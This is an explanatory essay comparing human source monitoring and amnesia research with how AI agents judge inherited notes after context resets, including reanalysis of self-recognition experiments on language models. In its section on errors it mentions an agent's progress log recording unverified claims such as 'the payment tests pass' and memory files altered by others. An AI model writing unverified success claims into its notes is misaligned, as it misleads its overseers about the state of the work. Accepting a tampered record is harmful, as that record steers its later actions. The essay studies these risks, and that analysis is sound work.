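# Human source monitoring, cryptomnesia and memory aids as models for how AI agents treat notes from earlier sessions

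## What a person and a resumed AI agent have to go on

Source monitoring is the set of processes people use to judge where a memory came from. They may have seen something, heard it from someone else, concluded it or only imagined it. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the everyday example of someone deciding whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it. Its example of an everyday failure is someone telling a joke to the person they heard it from. AI agents that work on long tasks now face a similar problem. They regularly continue from notes that an earlier session left, with no memory of writing them, and have to decide who wrote the notes and how far to trust them.

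A man whom news reports call William has kept no memory for longer than 90 minutes since a root-canal treatment under local anaesthetic, as Medical Xpress (2015) reported, and every day he believes it is the day of that appointment. He knows who he is, and his personality did not change. He manages his life with an electronic diary and prompts. His phone holds a guide to his present life titled "First thing — read this", according to Firstpost. He depends on notes like these each morning to learn that years have passed.

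The other reader is a hypothetical but ordinary software agent partway through building a web application. Its work record grew too long, so the system around it replaced the record with a one-page summary. One line of the summary is "the payment tests pass", but the agent has no memory of running any tests. It can rely on the line, run the tests again, or look for evidence of where the line came from. William was in roughly the same position at breakfast.

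### How an agent comes to read old notes

A language model takes in text and produces text that continues it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a function, learned in training, from an input x to an output. Such a function has no memory, so anything new since training has to enter through x. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model reads its input, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result as more text, and chooses again. All of this has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can read at one time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that recall from the window gets worse as it fills.

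When a session ends or the context window runs out, the model keeps what training put into its weights but loses that session's observations, tool outputs and intermediate reasoning (*The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, 2026). Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, writes that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Developers have several ways to work around this.

Compaction replaces a long working record with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which the model itself summarizes the older turns, and developers can keep the last few turns word for word. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a variant that starts once the input passes a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The system asks the model to write down the state of the task, the next steps and what it has learned,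 for a future context where the raw history "may not be accessible". It then drops everything before the summary. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a similar process, which takes a full context window and returns a compacted one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a native form of compaction that compresses the conversation into a representation specific to the provider, so a model working from it may have no readable note.

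Developers can also clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a handoff note. Anthropic calls this a context reset and distinguishes it from compaction, in which the same agent continues with a shortened history. The distinction matters less for source monitoring, because in both cases the model is working from an account of events that are no longer in its input.

A memory store is a set of records that persists between sessions. The one in Anthropic's *Memory tool* is a directory of files that the model can create, read, edit and delete. Anthropic automatically instructs a model with this tool to view the directory before doing anything else, and to assume that it may be interrupted at any moment. For long software projects, the company recommends that the model set up a progress log in the first session and start every later session by reading it. It also recommends marking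 a feature complete only after testing it end to end, which keeps the log trustworthy. But the model in a later session cannot tell from the log alone whether this advice was followed earlier.

An agent that continues a task after its context was cleared or compacted is a resumed agent, and any text it reads from an earlier session is an inherited note. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) writes the cycle of acting and note-taking as two equations:

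$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step t, the model π chooses an action a based on the new input x, what the reading function R retrieves from the memory M, and its current goals g. The writing function U then updates the memory using the input, the action, the environment's feedback o and any reward signal r. Each version of the memory depends on the previous version and on an action that the previous version helped to choose. A mistake in a note can therefore lead to an action, which can produce more notes that agree with the mistake. In the paper's words, "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

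An agent may read a note that it did not write. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and edits agents' memories, either automatically or after a developer's review. William did not write his guide alone either. Firstpost credits it to his wife, and IFLScience credits it to both of them.

### Amnesia and the missing trace

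Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting new memories of events after an injury or illness. The best-known case is H.M. (1926–2008), whose surgeon removed part of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain to relieve epilepsy. Squire and Wixted (2011) describe profound forgetfulness without general intellectual loss or perceptual disorder. H.M. also lost some memories from before the operation. According to *The Nature of Amnesia*, his IQ was above average, his language was normal, and he could still learn new motor skills without remembering the practice.

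K.C., who injured his head in a motorcycle accident in 1981, is perhaps the closer match to an agent. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that his language, working memory and general intellect were intact, and that he kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident. He could not form new memories or re-experience events from any part of his life. A language model at the start of a session likewise has broad general knowledge and can reason about the text it is given, but has no record of its own earlier work.

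The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared language models to a coworker with anterograde amnesia whose only short-term memory is the context window (remarks collected by Wang, 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*). *SEA-Eval* (2026) uses the cognitive science term "episodic amnesia" for agents that reason well within a task but start the next one from nothing.

Unlike H.M., who got better at tasks through practice he could not recall, a model whose weights stay fixed gains no such skill from a day's work and can carry forward only what is in writing. The two are more alike in how they use instructions. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. received spoken instructions afresh each time he did a practised task, and could use them each time. This likeness concerns the information available and implies nothing about experience, such as the feeling of having only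 just woken, which neurologists know from Clive Wearing and *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients*.

People without amnesia have more to go on because they can infer a memory's source partly from the qualities of the trace an event left. The memory carries no label giving its source, as *Monitoring what is real* explains. People also reason from plausibility. Someone may decide that they must have read a claim in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics, and *Source memory for advertisements* notes that this kind of judgment requires no memory of the reading.

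A resumed agent has no trace of the earlier session, only the text of the note, its general knowledge, and labels. A role label marks text as coming from the user, a tool, stored memory or the model itself. Human memory has nothing like it, and an accurate label could make the agent's task easier than a person's. But the surrounding software attaches the label, usually to a whole block of text, and a summary in one block may mix what the user wanted, what a tool returned and what the model guessed. A file in a memory store may come with even less information about its source. Under Anthropic's specification, viewing a file returns its text with line numbers, and listing the directory returns names and sizes. Neither includes an author or a date unless someone wrote one into the text.

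So the agent is more like the amnesic reader than the ordinary one. A patient described in *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia*, who still introduced his wife as his fiancée after their wedding, once worked out that it must be Sunday because he was wearing a suit. Agents can use clues in the same way. Anthropic's coding agent starts a session with the project's recent commits (saved changes to the code) in its context, so it can check a note about finished work against them.

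### Three questions about a note

An agent that reads "the payment tests pass" in its notes still has to work out who wrote the line, what evidence supports it, and whether to act on it. People tend to treat these as one question, which causes much of the confusion about agents' memory.

The line's author may be the same model in an earlier session, the user, another agent, or a process that tidied the notes overnight.

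The line may be based on observation, inference or hearsay. In the earlier session, the agent may have run the tests and seen them pass, fixed a bug and concluded that they would now pass, or been told by the user that they passed. *The effect of disagreement on children’s source memory performance* treats perception, hearsay and inference as the simplest and most common sources that people give for their beliefs, and explains why even the believer finds them hard to separate. A person who expects rain after watching a forecast may believe it because of the map, the presenter's words or reasoning from both. People seem to acquire most of their beliefs without noting the source, and work it out afterwards if someone asks.

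Endorsement is the decision to rely on a memory or record. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish what influenced an agent's action from what supports it, using the example of a false memory item that causes an action but doesn't support it. Their survey is about provenance, the record of who produced a statement, when, and from what evidence. If the software logged a test run as it happened, the log can show that the run took place, but they count an agent's own statement that it ran the tests as a self-report, the weakest kind of record.

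Knowing who wrote a note does not settle the other two questions. The agent's own note may be worthless because it recorded a guess, and a stranger's note may be safe to use because the full test output is attached. Authorship is useful mainly as evidence for answering those questions, for instance when the author could not run the tests or had a reason to mislead.

### The errors

Mistakes about who wrote a text fit in a small table. For an agent, "own" is ambiguous, but most plainly it means that the same model generated the text, in this session or an earlier one.

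| | The reader judges it their own | The reader judges it another's |
|---|---|---|
| **One's own content** | Correct | Giving-away error, for a recalled idea; disowning, for a written record |
| **Another's content** | Cryptomnesia, also called unconscious plagiarism | Correct |

Cryptomnesia here means recalling another person's idea as one's own. The word also covers producing an old idea while believing it is new. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, list cryptomnesia among the phenomena their account of source judgments addresses. A giving-away error is the reverse, recalling one's own idea as someone else's. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* discusses similar errors about actions, where people remember doing what they only watched or watching what they did. Disowning includes mistakes about who wrote a record, but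 also denying that one meant the words or was properly conscious when writing them.

The table omits two errors because a reader can make them while naming the author correctly. One is accepting an altered record. An agent that wrote nearly all of a progress log can correctly judge the file to be its own and still accept a single line that someone else changed. Wang and colleagues found no report of protection against this kind of tampering in the descriptions of the systems they reviewed, so an agent can trust a record only as far as it can trust whoever holds it.

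The other error is losing the source of a claim, or the doubt attached to it. An early note might say "the payment tests probably pass, but the test server was down". Two summaries later, only "the payment tests pass" is left, even though the same author wrote every version and nobody tampered with them. A similar error in people is source amnesia, which is remembering a fact but forgetting where one learned it. In an agent, the loss can happen in the written notes themselves, because agents of this kind, as *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes them, combine fixed weights with text memory that they edit themselves.

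### When a human error carries over

Language models learn from human writing, so they can easily produce outputs that look like human memory errors, such as "I don't remember writing that." This resemblance is weak evidence that the errors have the same cause. A human error carries over to a resumed agent only if its cause in people is also present in the model, the text the agent reads or the software that handles its notes.

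A person may disown a diary entry because reading it brings back no sense of having written it, while an agent may disown a note because the software labelled it as the user's. Both might use the same words, but correcting the label would fix only the agent's mistake, so studies of the person are a poor guide to the agent. The judgment about the left-wing newspaper is a better candidate for comparison. People make it by relying on what is plausible when nothing else settles the source, and an agent with general knowledge and an unlabelled note is in the same position.

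An agent that fails the test may still make the same mistake for a different reason, and then research on humans cannot be used to predict when the mistake will occur or what would prevent it.

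## How people judge where a memory came from

The main account of why people mistake where a memory came from grew out of research on how they understand what they read and hear. In a 1973 study that the psychologist Marcia Johnson and colleagues recount, people who heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor often remembered hearing that he broke it. Presumably they had inferred the likely result and later mistook it for part of the sentence. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, Johnson recalls being uneasy about this view of memory. If people add so much to what they take in, something must keep them from drifting into fabrication.

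Johnson and Carol Raye proposed a model in 1981 of how people tell real events from imagined ones. In 1993, Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay expanded it into the source monitoring framework, which covers every kind of source.

### What people judge from

Memories carry no label saying where they came from, so people judge a memory's source from whatever comes to mind with it. That can include where and when something happened, how it looked or sounded, what it meant and how it felt. It can also include traces of mental work, which psychologists call cognitive operations, such as searching for a word, building an image or reasoning to a conclusion. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers a news story with sound but no pictures, and so attributes it to radio rather than television.

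Memories of perceived events usually contain more sensory detail and more information about place and time, while memories of imagined events usually contain more traces of mental work. Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988), in *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns*, compare the memory of seeing an enjoyable film with the memory of only thinking about seeing it. Someone who saw the film would probably remember much more about where they saw it, how particular scenes looked and how the characters were related. But these differences hold only on average, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. So people have to compare what they remember with what they expect each kind of memory to be like.

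*Monitoring what is real* describes two ways this could work: people might match the memory against similar earlier ones, or they might combine its features by weight. In its simplest form the weighted version is a sum:

$$S = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Here f is how much of feature i comes to mind, and w is how strongly that feature counts towards the event having really happened. Sensory detail has a positive weight and mental effort a negative one. The person judges that the event happened if S exceeds a criterion k. An unusually vivid daydream can push S above k, as a real event would, so the person can be wrong without any special malfunction. Johnson and colleagues treat it as a basic tenet of the framework that the same mechanisms produce accurate and inaccurate judgements.

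The framework covers three kinds of judgement. Reality monitoring separates what a person perceived from what they thought or imagined, as when someone wonders whether they saw their keys on the hall table or only pictured them there. External source monitoring separates one outside source from another, as when someone tries to remember which of two colleagues mentioned that the office would close early. Internal source monitoring separates different things that a person produced themselves, such as a remark they made aloud in a meeting and one they only thought of making.

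Most experiments test only some of these. At a 2026 conference, Schönung, Sahakyan and colleagues presented a task with four sources, designed to measure all three kinds in the same people. They suspect that narrower tests are one reason for the contradictory findings about schizotypy, a set of personality traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia. Theorists have focused most on reality monitoring. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, treat the need for it as a consequence of being able to plan, because a creature that can simulate events away from its immediate surroundings risks mistaking the simulation for reality. They argue that how the creature can guard against this mistake depends on how it uses imagination to guide behaviour.

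### Did I send that email?

Suppose a tenant wonders whether they emailed their landlord to give notice or only planned to. The tenant would be the source of both the email and the plan, so this is internal source monitoring. But sending an email involves seeing and doing things, so the cues are much the same as in reality monitoring.

A tenant trying to remember whether they sent an email recalls its wording at once and feels sure, so they conclude that they sent it. This is a heuristic judgement, a quick one based on whatever features are active, with little or no deliberation. The evidence is weak, because the tenant would remember the wording even if they had only planned the email. They also remember struggling over the sentence about the deposit, which shows that they composed the message, but they could have left it as a draft. Remembering the window closing after they pressed "send"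 would be better evidence, but they press "send" dozens of times a week, so the memory could be of another email.

In a systematic judgement, which is slower, a person retrieves more information and reasons about it. The tenant recalls writing the message on a train, losing the signal in a tunnel and putting the phone away. The landlord normally answers within a day but hasn't answered, so the quick conclusion now looks doubtful. Johnson and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party and then recalls that Frank was out of town that weekend.

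How carefully people check where a memory came from depends on their goals. They usually check when a mistake would be expensive, as it would be for the tenant, who may lose a month's rent. When replying to a lunch invitation, they would probably accept the first answer that came to mind.

Distraction can make a memory's source harder to identify, whether it occurs when the memory forms or when someone tries to recall it. If the tenant was half listening to a phone call while writing, the details that would later identify the source may never have become attached to the rest of the memory. Concentrating on one's own feelings during an event can have the same effect. If the tenant is distracted when trying to remember, or has to answer quickly, they retrieve and check less. Evidence from brain damage fits this division between storing details and evaluating them. Johnson and colleagues attribute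 the binding of details into one memory mainly to the hippocampus, based on evidence from amnesic patients and brain imaging. Damage to frontal regions can produce confabulation, in which people sincerely report things that never happened.

The criterion also affects which errors people make. A tenant with a lax criterion is satisfied by remembering an email's wording, and will sometimes believe they sent emails that are still drafts. A tenant with a strict criterion wants to remember the confirmation on the screen, and will sometimes send the same email twice. Changing the criterion trades one error for the other without improving the memory. *Source memory for advertisements* points out that judging by plausibility works well when events follow the usual pattern and misleads when they don't. A tenant who nearly always sends an email straight after writing it will usually be right to assume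 they sent it.

Thinking more carefully about where a memory came from helps only if there is evidence of its source to find. *Trained but still tricked* (2026) tested whether training people to attend to the sources of their memories would protect them from false memories of their own past. The researchers gave some participants the training and others a distractor task, then repeated a procedure designed to implant memories of events that never happened. Among the trained participants, 28 of 137 came to believe in a false event, compared with 31 of 139 controls. Seven trained participants and four controls went further and reported a false memory. The study used only one implantation procedure, and the researchers suggest that memories produced this way may be especially hard to correct.

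### Mental effort as a cue

If people use traces of mental work to recognise their own ideas, they should more reliably recognise the ideas that took effort. Johnson, Raye, Foley and Foley (1981) tested this and found that people were less likely to confuse the source of answers that had taken effort to produce. In *Reality monitoring and psychotic hallucinations*, Bentall, Baker and Havers (1991) repeated the procedure with psychiatric patients and 22 non-patients, mostly nursing staff.

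An experimenter read out 16 clues, each a category and a letter. Some were hard ("a fruit beginning with T") and some were easy ("a type of dwelling beginning with H"), and participants had ten seconds to answer each one. Mixed in with the clues were 16 complete pairs, such as "a country – Norway", which participants only had to repeat. Half the pairs used uncommon examples of the category and half used common ones. A week later, participants took a surprise test. The experimenter read out the participant's own answers, the words from the pairs and eight new words, and the participant called each one "mine", "given" or "new". The table below shows how often the nursing staff and other non-patients answered "mine" and "given". The rest of their answers in each row were "new".

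| Word on the test | Called "mine" | Called "given" |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer to a hard clue | 81% | 8% |
| Own answer to an easy clue | 61% | 26% |
| Uncommon word the experimenter gave | 6% | 47% |
| Common word the experimenter gave | 9% | 52% |
| New word | 3% | 22% |

Participants wrongly attributed about three times as many of their easy answers as their hard ones to someone else. An easy answer like "house" comes so quickly that there is little mental work to remember. Hard answers are also rarer words, which might make them more memorable, but rarity made little difference to how well people identified the source of words the experimenter gave. The effort of finding the word therefore explains the difference better than its rarity.

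The last row of the table covers new words, which had no source in the experiment, so anyone who called one old was guessing. Participants credited these words to the experimenter about seven times as often as to themselves. This is the externalising bias, a tendency to judge that one's own product came from outside when unsure. New words show this bias most clearly because there is no product to remember.

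The title of Dodson and Schacter (2001), *If I had said it I would have remembered it*, summarizes the usual explanation. People expect to remember what they said or thought up themselves, so when a word feels familiar but they don't remember producing it, they conclude that they must have heard it. Mary Ann Foley and colleagues found the same tendency in 1983, after participants had said some words aloud and heard others. The inference is reasonable as long as people do remember their own words better. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a broadly similar test on language models, using word pairs.

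### Separating memory from bias

A person may give away their own ideas because they can't tell them from other people's, or because they are reluctant to claim anything they aren't sure of. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions made under uncertainty, separates these possibilities with two measures. Let H, the hit rate, be the share of a person's own items that they call their own. Let F, the false-alarm rate, be the share of other people's items that they call their own. Then sensitivity is

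$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

and bias is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d' of 0 means the person can't tell the sources apart. A c of 0 means the person favors neither answer, and with H and F defined like this, a positive c means the person is reluctant to say "mine".

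Suppose Ana claims 84% of her own ideas and 16% of other people's, which gives a d' of 2 and a c of 0. Ben claims 69% of his own and 7% of other people's, which gives almost the same d' and a c of about 0.5. They can tell the sources apart about equally well, but Ben is more cautious about claiming ideas. An experimenter who tested them only on their own ideas would wrongly conclude that Ben's memory was worse, since he attributes 31% of his ideas to other people, compared with 16% for Ana. A test of only other people's ideas would make Ben's memory look better.

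For the words that non-patients recognised as old in Bentall and colleagues' study, the formulas give a d' of about 2.6 for hard and uncommon words and about 1.6 for easy and common ones. The value of c is roughly −0.1 for the hard words and 0.3 for the easy ones. These figures are approximate because they use group averages rather than each person's answers. They suggest that people showed almost no externalising bias when they had a good cue, and that the bias appeared when the cue was weak.

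Source scores also depend on recognition, because people can't place a word they don't recognise. In the table, people correctly placed 81% of their own hard answers but only 47% of the uncommon words they had heard from the experimenter, mostly because they took many of the heard words to be new. Among the words they did recognise, they correctly placed 91% of their own and 89% of the experimenter's. *Misattributing the Source of Self-Generated Representations Related to Dissociative and Psychotic Symptoms* found a similar pattern. Participants recognised 88% of the words they had generated and 65% of the words they were given, but judged the source of both kinds about equally well, at 82% and 84%.

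*Does sleep benefit source memory?* attributes some of the inconsistent results in its field to measures that mix recognition with source memory. A common score is the share of all old items that people credit to the right source, which falls whenever recognition falls, even if source memory is unchanged. Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. According to *Adaptive memory*, people who answer "no" to "did you rate this word earlier for its relevance to survival?" may have forgotten the word, forgotten what they did with it, or guessed.

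Many researchers now use multinomial models, which estimate recognition, source memory and guessing separately. In a simple version, the chance that someone calls their own item "mine" is

$$P = Dd + D(1-d)g + (1-D)bg$$

where D is the chance of recognising the item, d the chance of also remembering its source, b the chance of guessing that an unrecognised item is old, and g the chance of guessing "mine" when the source is unknown. New words help to pin down g, because every source that someone gives for them is a guess. In the experiment by Bentall and colleagues, non-patients called 3% of new words "mine" and 22% "given", so g was about 3/25, or 0.12. When they had to guess a source, they guessed themselves about one time in eight.

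### How general the externalising bias is

The bias depends on the material. Hoffman (1997), in *Role of memory strength in reality monitoring decisions*, found that people remembered imagined words better than perceived ones and tended to say "perceived" when they wrongly recognised a new word. With pictures, they remembered the perceived ones better and tended to say "imagined" when they wrongly recognised a new one. Hoffman concludes that people attribute wrongly recognised items to whichever class of memories is weaker. If so, the bias towards outside sources arises because people remember their own words well, and it should disappear or reverse wherever their own products are the weaker memories.

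The bias can also reverse when people recall things together. In-Mind's *Was that how it happened?* describes a 2014 experiment by Ira Hyman and colleagues in which people studied word lists alone and then recalled them in pairs. Some words had been on both people's lists, some on one and some on neither. When later asked where each recalled word came from, participants wrongly credited words to themselves more often than to their partners, possibly because each had just studied their own list and a familiar word could plausibly have come from it. This is closer to the bias behind unconscious plagiarism. Testing people on who said what in a conversation may therefore produce different results from testing them on words an experimenter read out.

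Psychologists have also used the bias to explain hallucinated voices as thoughts that a person attributes to someone else. In the study by Bentall and colleagues, patients who heard voices credited 26% of their own hard answers to the experimenter. Patients with delusions but no history of hallucinations did so for 10%, and non-patients for 8%. The patients who heard voices also misattributed their hard answers almost as often as their easy ones, which suggests they relied little on effort as a cue.

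More recent evidence is less clear. *Is it inside my head?*, a 2026 experiment, compared 23 patients with schizophrenia with 24 healthy people. The patients were worse at recognising the source of words they had imagined, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the direction of their errors. An experiment this small could easily miss a modest difference. The patients also shared a diagnosis, whereas Bentall and colleagues had selected people by whether they currently heard voices. For dissociation, in which people feel detached from themselves or their surroundings, a literature search up to May 2025, reported in *Reality monitoring across disorders of reality*, found only four eligible experimental papers on reality monitoring.

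### Explaining results after the fact

A common worry about the framework is that it has so many adjustable parts that a researcher could fit it to almost any pattern of errors after seeing the results. The researcher could say that sensory detail misled people who confuse vivid images with real events, and that remembering making the images helped people who don't. The weights can also change with the task, and Johnson and colleagues describe the criteria as flexible.

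Finke and colleagues, who included Johnson, accepted a version of this criticism of Johnson's earlier work. In 1980 Francis Durso and Johnson had found that people were more likely to misremember an image as a picture if it had come to them spontaneously, as they answered questions such as what a knife is for, than if they had made it on purpose. Durso and Johnson attributed this to the spontaneous images taking less effort. But they had not varied effort directly, and Finke and colleagues called the interpretation reasonable but "post hoc".

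To vary the effort of imagining, the researchers drew unfamiliar symmetrical shapes, cut them in half and asked 24 students to imagine the missing halves. On a five-point scale, students rated the difficulty at 1.86 when the axis of symmetry was vertical and 2.50 when it was horizontal. Turning a drawing by 90 degrees could therefore change the effort without changing the material. The researchers predicted that easy completions would cause more confusion because they would leave less mental work to remember.

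In the main experiment, 96 new participants saw some shapes whole and some as halves. Half of the participants mentally completed the half shapes, while the others only rated how complex these shapes were. Everyone then tried to remember which shapes had appeared whole. Those who had imagined the missing halves did worse than the others when the symmetry was vertical, but equally well when it was horizontal. All the groups were about equally good at recognising which shapes were old, so the difference was in judging the source.

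That is good evidence that people use effort as a cue, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. Finke and colleagues were surprised that imagining the difficult halves did no harm at all. They suggested afterwards that remembering the effort had offset the confusion caused by the finished image. They also acknowledged that the easy images might have been more detailed, which would make them harder to tell from real shapes regardless of effort.

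Dodson and Schacter had 42 students study lists of related words such as "tired" and "dream". Some students said the words aloud, while others heard them. On the test, the students who had heard the words mistakenly recognised 72% of related words that had not been on the lists, such as "sleep". The rate was 51% for those who had said the words aloud, although both groups recognised the words they had studied about equally well. Dodson and Schacter proposed that the students who had spoken the words rejected a familiar word if they did not remember saying it.

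This explanation predicts that speaking should lose its advantage when people say some lists and hear others, because a word they don't remember saying might be one they heard. A rival explanation, that speaking helps people recall what was on each particular list, predicts that the advantage would remain. In a second experiment, with 27 students, false recognition was 58% for words related to spoken lists and 57% for words related to heard ones, as Dodson and Schacter had predicted. Both rates are closer to that of the students who had only spoken than to that of the students who had only listened. Dodson and Schacter take this as a sign that people kept expecting to remember saying a word even when that expectation was no longer a reliable guide.

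## What a language model can use to tell its own text

People can sometimes reject a familiar word because they don't remember saying it. A language model can't do that, but it usually has a transcript during a session, so it can check whether the word came from the user or from itself. After a context reset, it has to judge from the note alone.

### Which cues survive a reset

During a session, a model has four kinds of evidence about who wrote a piece of text.

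| Cue | During the session | After a context reset |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange itself | Available until compaction drops it | Gone |
| Internal activations from earlier turns | Available while those turns stay in the context | Gone |
| Role label | Marks the model's turns as its own | Shows how the note arrived, not who wrote it |
| Style and predictability of the text | Available | Available if the note keeps the original wording |

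The conversation is the most direct evidence, because the model can find the turn where the text first appeared, and that turn has a role label. But when an agent reads a note from a memory file, the text usually comes back as a tool result, even if the same model wrote it.

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads each token, can hold information that the text doesn't, including what the model was about to write. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some Claude models use these traces of an earlier intention to disavow a word that an experimenter inserted into their responses. A model reading notes from an earlier session computes new activations from the notes, so it has no earlier intention to compare the notes with.

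Style survives from one session to the next because it is part of the text. It can also indicate which model wrote the text. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites work in which trained classifiers identified the model behind a text with high accuracy. But style doesn't identify the session. Two agents running on the same model write alike, so neither could tell from style alone which of them wrote a note.

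### A word test for a long session

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* adapts the word tests that psychologists give to people, using pairs of related words from an earlier human study. On half the trials, a model received both words and had to copy the second. On the other half, it received one word and a blank to fill with a word of its own. It then judged whether the second word was "external" (supplied in the prompt) or "internal" (its own), and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

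The study tested six models with downloadable weights. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, each size with and without extra training to tolerate lower numerical precision. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and a version of Llama 4 that uses only part of its network for each token.

In the first experiment, the models judged each pair straight away, either in the same reply or a couple of turns later. All six correctly identified every word they had made up, across 1,728 trials. They were less reliable on words they had been given. With the questions in separate turns, Llama 3.3 got all the supplied words right and the standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma got 47.9%, about chance.

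Many of the errors began with bad copying. When that Gemma model had to do everything in one reply, it miscopied the supplied word on 63.2% of trials. The "second word" was then partly its own invention, so its source was ambiguous. On the 53 trials where it copied correctly, it always judged the source correctly. Splitting the task into turns cut the copying errors to 10.4%, but its accuracy in judging the source of correctly copied words fell to 53.5%.

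The perfect score on self-generated words is also limited evidence that a model can recognise its own text, because a model that defaults to "internal" will get all its own words right. The models leaned towards "internal" in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and format.

The second experiment added a delay. A model first worked through 10 or 20 word pairs, making up the second word in half of them and being given it in the other half. It then saw the first word of each pair and had to judge where the second had come from. The researchers ran 4,800 of these conversations, half of them with feedback after every answer. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76.3% of the supplied words but only 38.5% of the words they had made up, which reversed the earlier result.

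All the words were still in the context window during this test. To answer correctly, a model only had to find the pair in the conversation and check whether the user's message contained a second word or a blank. The experiment therefore represents a long session well, where the evidence is available but the model may fail to use it. We can learn little from it about what happens after a reset, when the evidence is no longer in the context.

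### How much of the reversal is bias

To calculate d' (sensitivity) and c (bias) for these results, let H be the share of self-generated words that the models called "internal", which is 0.385. Let F be the share of supplied words that they called "internal", which is 1 − 0.763, or 0.237. Then

$$d' = z(0.385) - z(0.237) \approx -0.292 + 0.716 \approx 0.42$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(-0.292 - 0.716) \approx 0.50$$

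A d' of 0.42 is low. At that sensitivity, unbiased models would have been right about 58% of the time on both kinds of word. The gap between 76% and 38% comes from the models' bias toward "external", which they answered on about 69% of tests although it was correct on half. The order in which the prompt listed the two answers made no reliable difference.

With feedback, the models correctly judged 56.5% of supplied words and 56.7% of their own. The same calculation gives a d' of about 0.33 and a c of almost 0. On these pooled figures, feedback removed the preference for "external" but did not help the models tell the sources apart.

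However, the pooled figures describe none of the six models well. When the researchers calculated d' separately for each conversation without feedback, most models were near 0, while Llama 3.3 averaged 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. One of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma models misjudged all its own words in 376 of 400 conversations, which suggests that it answered "external" almost regardless of the evidence. A model that always does this scores 100% on supplied words and 0% on its own. Averaging a few models like that with one that can do the task makes it look as if models in general have a weak ability.

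Feedback also affected the models differently. After 10 pairs, Llama 3.3 improved to a d' of 2.28, while the standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma dropped to −0.95. A negative d' means that Gemma was systematically giving the wrong answer, whereas guessing would give a d' near 0. Feedback also more than tripled the odds of miscopying a supplied word.

The models' confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they were right. In the delayed test, their ratings on the six-point scale averaged 0.001 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and depended mostly on which model was answering. Even for Llama 3.3, with feedback after 10 pairs, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 34% of the time. That figure reflects different levels of confidence for the two kinds of word. Among supplied words alone, feedback made its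 confidence more informative.

The preference for "external" resembles the externalising bias in people, and the researchers similarly attribute the advantage for supplied words to richer perceptual detail. I doubt that explains the advantage in most of these models.

A supplied word and one the model generated are both plain tokens in the same conversation, and a fixed preference for one answer accounts for most of the pattern. The usual explanation for the pattern in people is that they expect to remember their own words. The experiment did not test whether models have the same expectation.

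### Recognising text without a record of writing it

After a reset, a model can judge whether it wrote a text only from regularities in the text. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "amnesic authorship attribution" and tests it by having a model continue a short passage and later tell its continuation from the original human one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of 18 models to score above 50% on all 15 abilities in the benchmark, including self-recognition, where 50% is chance.

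Telling one's own text from another model's is harder. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. Every model then read all the texts one at a time and said whether it had written each one. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Answering "no" every time would have scored 90%, because each model had written only a tenth of the texts.

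Most of the models rarely answered "yes", and GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never did. In one case GPT-5 reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Such a strict criterion can hide some ability. If a reader has a d' of 1 and one text in ten is its own, it will be right most often by answering "yes" only when the evidence favours its own authorship by at least nine to one. It would then claim fewer than 5% of its own texts and score 90.1%, while a reader with no ability could score 90% by always answering "no".

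A strict criterion doesn't explain everything. When Bai and colleagues asked ten models which of them had written each text, the models were right 10% to 11% of the time, and guessing would have scored 10%. They attributed 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones to the GPT or Claude families, which had written 40%. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves as the author. Giving them the list of possible authors before the yes-or-no question barely helped.

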